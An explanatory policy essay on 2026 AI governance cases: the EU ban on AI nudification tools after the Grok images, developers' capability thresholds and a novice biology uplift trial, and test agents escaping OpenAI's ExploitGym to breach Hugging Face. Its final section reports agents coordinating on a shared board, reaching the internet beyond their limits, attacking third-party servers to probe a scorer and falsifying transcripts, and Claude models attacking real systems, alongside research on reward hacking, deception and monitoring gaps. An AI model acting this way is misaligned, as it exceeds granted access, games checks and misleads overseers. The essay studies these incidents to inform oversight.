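The ban took almost a year, which was quick by EU standards. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. This time, lawmakers could add the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act that they were already negotiating. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw the package as an opportunity to close a perceived gap in the law. If the scandal had happened a year later, a ban might have had to wait for a new bill.

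The Grok images were also an unusually easy case for a regulator that relies on evidence. Anyone could see them, the victims included prominent politicians, and sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. Regulators may not respond within three weeks when a harm is less visible.

### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Software that undresses people in images had existed for years. The app DeepNude attracted worldwide coverage in 2019, and in January 2024 sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the company temporarily blocked searches for her name. The European Commission had also asked Apple and Google how they kept harmful apps, including "nudify apps", away from users of their app stores. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission requested information from Apple on its age verification systems* dates the request to Apple to 10 October 2025, about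 75 days before the new button appeared on X.

So regulators and X knew about this kind of abuse. Regulators may not have known that X was about to put the tool in front of all its users, but X did. The second claim, that the harm was foreseeable but there was no duty to act on existing evidence, is therefore stronger than the first. It still needs correcting, because much of that duty already existed in the EU.

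The DSA requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, both every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to Vergnolle, none of the three annual reports X had published assessed Grok. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk, on the grounds that X had it under control. Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

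Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in its reports. X could argue that Grok is a separate product, and the Commission has not yet ruled on whether X met its duties. If Vergnolle is right, the law already required X to look for this danger, but X could leave Grok out for years without consequences. New York employers have similar freedom because they decide for themselves whether the city's audit law covers their software.

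Regulators can enforce risk-assessment duties without waiting for a scandal. In October 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of a new Instagram feature before launching it.

The DSA did leave gaps. It covers the systems that platforms use, while national authorities must order the removal of individual illegal images. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* quotes an official as saying that platforms can carry out such orders within hours, but this helps only after somebody has found the image. It was less clear whether the law prohibited the apps. Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps* reports that more than 50 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission about this after the scandal. A small website that digitally undresses people also had no duty to produce a risk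 report, because it is not a very large platform.

### What the EU banned

The European Union's amending regulation prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company that puts a system on the market breaks the rule in either of two cases:

- It intends the system to produce such material.
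- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

The second case is the relevant one for a general product such as Grok, and it combines precaution with evidence. A company must consider foreseeable misuse before release and respond if people later find a way around the safeguards. This comes close to the missing duty to act on evidence already held, and unlike the DSA's risk reports, it also applies to small companies. Users break the rule only if they intend to make the prohibited material.

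The drafters tried to keep the ban from covering harmless cases. Companies may still develop the technical ability to make such images, and the ban excludes cartoonish depictions, virtual clothes fitting that does not expose intimate parts, and medical uses with the patient's consent. Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on the state of the art and on how the company distributes the system. This flexibility is useful for openly released models, whose developers cannot monitor every copy, but it also makes it easier for companies to dispute whether their safeguards are adequate. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

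The ban on non-consensual images of adults covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, but the regulation expressly excludes partial nudity that shows neither, which is surprising given the law's origins. A fake picture of Ebba Busch in an ordinary bikini would therefore probably fall outside the ban, although X's own restrictions from January cover such pictures. Other laws may still protect the person shown.

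According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten leading undressing sites still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect. UA.News, citing Politico, adds that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

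The Commission can now enforce the ban itself for AI built into a very large platform. The regulation makes the platform's own DSA risk assessment the first step in examining such a system. X's assessments left Grok out, which complicates this step, but the AI Office can also investigate violations on its own.

### Why a compute threshold would not have helped

xAI's largest language models almost certainly exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company therefore probably already had the extra duties for systemic risk, though the Commission could not yet enforce them. The threshold identified a developer that deserved attention but gave no warning about the button.

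A compute threshold could hardly have flagged the edit button, because adding one to a finished model requires no new training run. X didn't need a training run to restrict the feature in January either. The amount of abuse depended on who could edit whose photographs, which requests Grok refused and how easily the results spread on X. A regulator could have checked these things in a short test before launch, for example by asking Grok to undress a consenting adult in a photograph.

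Much smaller models can cause the same harm. Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator from 2022, took about 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, according to its developers. At the chip's rated speed, about 1.1 × 10^18 operations an hour, the total was at most

150,000 × 1.1 × 10^18 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The EU would have to lower its threshold about sixtyfold to cover that model, and would then also presume systemic risk in many harmless models. Adapting an existing image generator to produce nudes takes far less computing power than training that model did.

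Regulators can act against small tools by putting pressure on the companies that help people find them. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. The San Francisco City Attorney had already demanded in July that Apple and Google remove 13 such apps, according to Primetel's *Big Tech under fire as regulators demand total wipeout* (2026). Traffic is also a better guide than compute to which tools matter most. The ten sites Agora examined had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU.

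## Developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons risk

In the Grok case, regulators could act on the images. Waiting for similar evidence of harm from AI and biological weapons would be dangerous, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Leading AI developers have instead set their own rules based on capability thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both activated safeguards under these rules without having shown that the models in question were dangerous. A laboratory trial published in February 2026 offers the best direct evidence of whether those safeguards were needed.

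### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they are not. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, works through the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment has three parts:

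- **The ability.** The model could advise a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10%.
- **The test.** Ideally, testers would compare novices with and without the model on the real task. In practice they use harmless laboratory work or, much more often, written questions about biology and chemistry.
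- **The safeguards.** The developer may release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

The written questions are easier than the real task. A model that fails them would probably make a poor adviser, but one that passes may still be far from dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that safeguards start when a model appears from its test results to be close to having the dangerous ability.

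Transformer noted that this closely resembles the 2024 proposal by Bommasani and colleagues to agree on responses in advance. Sceptics can accept such a rule because, if the ability never arrives, the rule will have required little more than testing. Karnofsky doesn't recommend the method for harms that build up through many small incidents, which seem to include biased hiring.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's precautions in 2025

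Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model needs ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold for requiring them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it "could not rule out" that the model needed them. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold not to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the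 protections before they were required, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They are meant to stop the model from helping with a long project, not from giving single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it tightened security to prevent theft of the model's weights. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are very large, this limit would make copying them slow and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

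OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. The company treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which under OpenAI's rules means it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this.

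The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting, and worse than the typical biologist with a PhD at correcting faulty laboratory instructions. But testers from the biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten hard questions that required searching scattered research papers, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven invited experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could delay even semi-experienced people by months.

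OpenAI acted because several improvements, each minor in isolation, could together carry a model across the threshold. This reasoning avoids the problem of comparing each model only with the one before it. OpenAI gave the same precautionary explanation for its next major model, GPT-5, that August. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers.

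### How "cannot rule out" moves the burden of proof

Under the policy Anthropic used in 2025, a model needed the stronger protections if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Restrictions on a product usually apply only after somebody shows that it is dangerous, but this policy required safeguards while the risk was still uncertain, much as the Wingspread participants wanted.

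The choice of default matters most when a test is informative but not conclusive. Suppose testers initially believe that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Their test flags 90% of dangerous models, but also 30% of safe ones. If it flags this model, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25%.

If the test flags the model, a rule that requires proof of danger would still allow its release without safeguards, but one that requires safeguards unless the chance of danger is below, say, 5% would not. If the test doesn't flag the model, that chance falls to about 1.6%, and both rules would allow its release without safeguards.

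The default also matters when a test saturates, meaning that nearly every new model gets a high score and the score no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. Developers can then carry on as before if the policy requires proof of danger, but if it requires them to rule danger out, they have to apply the safeguards or design a better test.

Google DeepMind's default is closer to usual practice. Shah and colleagues write that it tests whether a model has the abilities needed for severe harm and introduces safeguards only if it finds those abilities. It can prepare the safeguards earlier, using forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold.

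They prepare first for foreseeable risks from systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which clearly include help with biological and chemical weapons. They leave new risks from much more powerful systems to later research, on the assumption that AI won't improve in large, sudden jumps as computing and research effort grow. If it does, a risk they left for later could arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

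At all three companies, the burden of proof shifts only to the company's own staff. Anthropic had to persuade itself under its own policy, whereas a developer that disputes its model's systemic risk under the EU's AI Act has to persuade the Commission.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) is the closest public approximation to Karnofsky's ideal experiment. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers turned off.

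Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
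| Rate that outside forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core sequence could easily be due to chance. The AI group got further on average, and a higher share of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI, though a modest benefit is most likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

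The models available to the AI group included Claude Opus 4 and, in the last weeks, GPT-5. The developers had taken precautions for both because they couldn't rule out the risk. The participants resembled the people in Anthropic's definition, since about four-fifths were studying or had studied science or technology. The result makes it more likely that the 2025 precautions were unnecessary for people like these. It does not make them unreasonable, because nobody had this evidence when the companies had to decide.

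### What the trial leaves open

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's own summary, points out that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to detect a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% by the usual standards.

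The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. They could not measure whether AI leads more people to try. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 and doubled the number of attempts, there would be 2.8 times as many successes.

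A trial with novices also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who are better at noticing bad advice. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, all involving scientists, and stresses that the company acted voluntarily and that no law guards against such use.

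AI companies have since replaced all the models in the trial, and how much this matters depends on why the novices failed. If they mainly lacked manual skill, improving the written advice would help only a little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which supports this explanation. But Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so they could help novices more. No comparable laboratory result appears to exist for the models of 2026.

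Computer-based tests give much more alarming results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it. A developer that relies on such tests will probably raise false alarms about laboratory work. But the laboratory trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication, and by then the companies had released newer models. In terms of the earlier worked example, the trial is a more accurate test but is less likely to give an answer in time.

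### The novel-weapons threshold in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with known types of weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, covers help with novel types. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and deployed it with the same protections.

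Decisions about novel weapons have become harder. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June and concluded that it had not reached CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. The 2025 rule required stronger protection unless a model was clearly below the threshold, so a judgement this close might have triggered the next level of safeguards under that rule.

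Anthropic had also changed the definition of the threshold. The earlier text referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, since a model could help a team a great deal without replacing the world's best experts. The change appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published less than two weeks before the Mythos 5 decision. The timing is awkward, though it doesn't show that the new wording changed the decision.

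Saturated tests add to the uncertainty. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model reached the top of the scale on many tests, which left more to the company's judgement. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of a later model, Mythos 5.1, found that the decision on the CB-2 threshold depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for that threshold dated from May 2026.

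Developers can respond by writing new tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to predict the results of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet published. The model could not have memorised the answers, but 21 experiments are few, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab could add expertise outside the companies, but it will depend heavily on firms whose models it may have to criticise.

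Anthropic has acted on a forecast alone for a different threshold, which concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it.

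### Rules that companies can rewrite

In 2025, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more to an overall assessment of risk.

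Karnofsky had foreseen something like this in 2024. He accepted that early commitments might need escape clauses, because a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may lose its influence without making anyone safer. The argument has some force, but such a clause releases a developer from its promise when competition is closest, which is when the promise would restrain it most. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and thought governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

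Companies need to be able to revise these rules, since the science of testing is young and a fixed threshold might preserve a bad test. The European Commission's account of precaution also requires review, but in response to new scientific data. A competitor's progress may give a company more to lose from pausing or make the pause less effective, but it is not evidence that the company's model has become safer.

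thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports an exchange on this subject between Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed the abandoned commitment to slow down or stop among his complaints. Amodei answered with decisions that had cost the company something, including very strict filtering of biology requests and a delay to Mythos. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay.

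These examples show that a company can be cautious without a binding pledge. They are weaker evidence that it will stay cautious when caution becomes more expensive, because Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long. Amodei himself now wants a law that requires independent testing and lets regulators block a model's training or release. Some US states already require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but publishing a framework doesn't by itself stop a company from weakening it.

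### Legitimate users and determined attackers

Safeguards against rare misuse mostly interrupt people who mean no harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 conversations in a million are malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of those but also blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. It would block about 5,000 legitimate conversations and nine or ten malicious ones, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. Any classifier that looks for something this rare has the same problem.

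Classifiers that block dangerous requests will often interrupt biologists, whose questions look most like an attacker's. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* warns that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious would hinder research and push it towards less accountable services. Anthropic concedes that its classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests. It keeps the blocked range narrow, monitors the error rate and exempts organisations it has vetted. This approach is reasonable for a large university or drug company, but less so for a student or a small laboratory without an established relationship with Anthropic.

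Determined users may still get past models' safeguards. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to possible misuse. Safeguards have improved in at least one respect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had met its goal of finding weaknesses in its classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself.

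A developer's threshold does not cover models that other companies release openly, and users can remove those models' safeguards. Restrictions on materials apply no matter which model gave the advice. Karnofsky thought tight enough control over synthetic DNA and other key supplies might make some weapons infeasible even for someone with expert help. In 2026, the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

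## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools.) The damage was limited, but regulators can now check both compute thresholds and audits against a real event. In 2024, precautions against loss of human control over AI rested mostly on forecasts and experiments, and some opponents of SB 1047 dismissed the harms the bill addressed as theoretical. Developers' precautions against an AI-assisted biological attack still rest on forecasts and experiments, because nobody has yet seen such an attack.

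### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal software store. Some reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they gained access to Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

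METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

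The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to check their method too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for answers. A month later, METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not help them.

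Agents often noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, then joined the attack anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them took part. Some refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. A similar message board had appeared during training in May, and an internal team noticed both the messages and some unauthorised internet access late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, the company rebuilt the affected system. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running a day later.

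Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July.

### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI let them in voluntarily and did not have to publish so much detail.

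On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, and METR substantially revised its report. An auditor who accepted the first selection would have understood much less about the intrusion.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and it agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were adequate. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that in some editorial decisions it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Refusing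 a fee does not entirely remove this conflict of interest, which is similar to that of hiring-software auditors who want to be hired again.

Because of the volume of material, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Agents running on that model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, also contained entries that agents had falsified. The examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, but better forgeries would be harder to find. Auditors of AI agents therefore have to consider whether the agents have changed the records, in addition to the problem of missing data that auditors face in New York.

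### Breaches at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest from April, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor.

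The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, decided that it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That fairly describes the false instructions, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well.

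Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An auditor who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to check about 55,000 for a 95% chance. For failures this rare, auditors need to search all the records. Victims may not notice the intrusions either, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not detected them.

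Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was "no longer hypothetical", but did not prove an industry pattern.

### The research evidence on loss of control

Formal research supports fears about loss of control less strongly, partly because it lags behind the technology. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 for evidence of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control.

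Three of the authors scored each study on three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity:** whether the study measures the property it claims to measure.
- **Content validity:** whether it covers all the important aspects of that property.
- **External validity:** whether its results are likely to hold outside the experiment.

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Two or more scores of "reasonable", with none "insufficient", made the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what the study had found. Any other combination made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The studies for each property were then combined, and the result was speculative if the evidence was evenly split. The last two columns of the table show how the judgements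 would change with stricter or more lenient scoring.

| Property | Judgement | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other machines) | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that fitted its training) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
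| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of its own circumstances) | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
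| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarize the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. The only study with a "highly" rating, by Phuong and co-authors, counted as evidence against situational awareness.

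Research on reward hacking helps explain the low ratings. In a 2024 experiment, Denison and co-authors trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the code that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in less than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The experiment showed that models can learn to cheat in this way, but not that they would do so after ordinary training.

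The ratings involve a lot of judgement. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, and most of their ratings fell in the middle category. The choice of studies probably favoured alarming results, because the authors looked for influential work and null results attract less attention. That bias makes the cautious conclusion more credible, especially because three of the authors, including Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which had pressed the EU to regulate general-purpose models.

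The attack on Hugging Face was more realistic than the studies, since nobody had designed the test to provoke it. It is strong evidence that reward hacking can occur outside a contrived experiment. The falsified transcripts are also evidence of deception, though METR found that the agents had meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown. It also had no comparison group, and the agents OpenAI was testing lacked the safeguards of its commercial products.

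Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. To test whether an agent would spread across the internet and resist removal, for example, researchers would have to give it a real opportunity to do so. ExploitGym illustrates the problem, because OpenAI removed safeguards to get a more accurate measurement and the test itself then caused harm. Regulators who demand equally strong evidence for every risk will tend to neglect risks that are too dangerous to test.

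People could use this argument to excuse weak evidence for almost any fear. Uuk and colleagues limit it by recommending better tests, monitoring and incident reports, much as Casper and colleagues did, and by warning regulators not to divert resources from better-documented risks.

### Models that the public never used

An audit limited to released products, like New York City's audits of hiring software, would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Only a small number of OpenAI employees used that model, for research. One of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was also internal.

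Even an audit of GPT-5.6 Sol as sold to customers would have examined a different configuration from the one used in the laboratory. OpenAI later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. A favourable audit of the commercial version could therefore have been accurate without giving any warning of what happened in the laboratory.

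The useful evidence was in OpenAI's internal records from May and June. To find it in time, an outside auditor would have needed access to training runs, test transcripts and security alerts, and the authority to raise concerns with someone who could stop a run. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors before making this estimate, so the system might work less well against a new kind of failure. The company already monitored many of its training runs before July but had not applied the monitors to these tests. An audit could have found that gap without predicting the attack.

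### Why coverage by compute was not enough

OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure for its training compute. Both models almost certainly exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which dozens of less advanced models had already passed. The threshold therefore covered the right kind of model and the right company but, as with Grok, gave no indication of what was about to go wrong.

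Much of the danger came from how OpenAI ran the models. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave them a shared service to communicate through, and let some of them work on impossible tasks for a very long time. It had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. That training may help explain why the internal model accounted for much more of the attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about the same scale, although the difference may also reflect how many agents of each kind were running. Training compute does not measure how a developer runs its agents or which behaviors it trains them to have.

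The duties attached to the threshold include adversarial testing, and the agents escaped during a test of dangerous abilities. A regulator who requires more such tests should also set standards for the environments where developers run them. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. The threshold made it easier for the European Commission to question both companies afterwards, but this did not help Hugging Face in July.

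### Two readings of the same summer

No catastrophe followed, and some people take this as evidence that society can learn from AI incidents as they happen. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI identify its own agents' activity, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. Both companies then tightened their controls. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because only the newest of its three models stopped, though it acknowledged that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

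The companies also accepted delays. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that it also temporarily halted training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. In September it paused training again and shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

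OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", with good reason. The agents did limited harm largely because they were trying to pass a test. Agents with similar abilities could do much more damage if they had a more destructive aim or if people directed them to attack. OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Uuk's November newsletter reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, also thinks such incidents are likely to recur.

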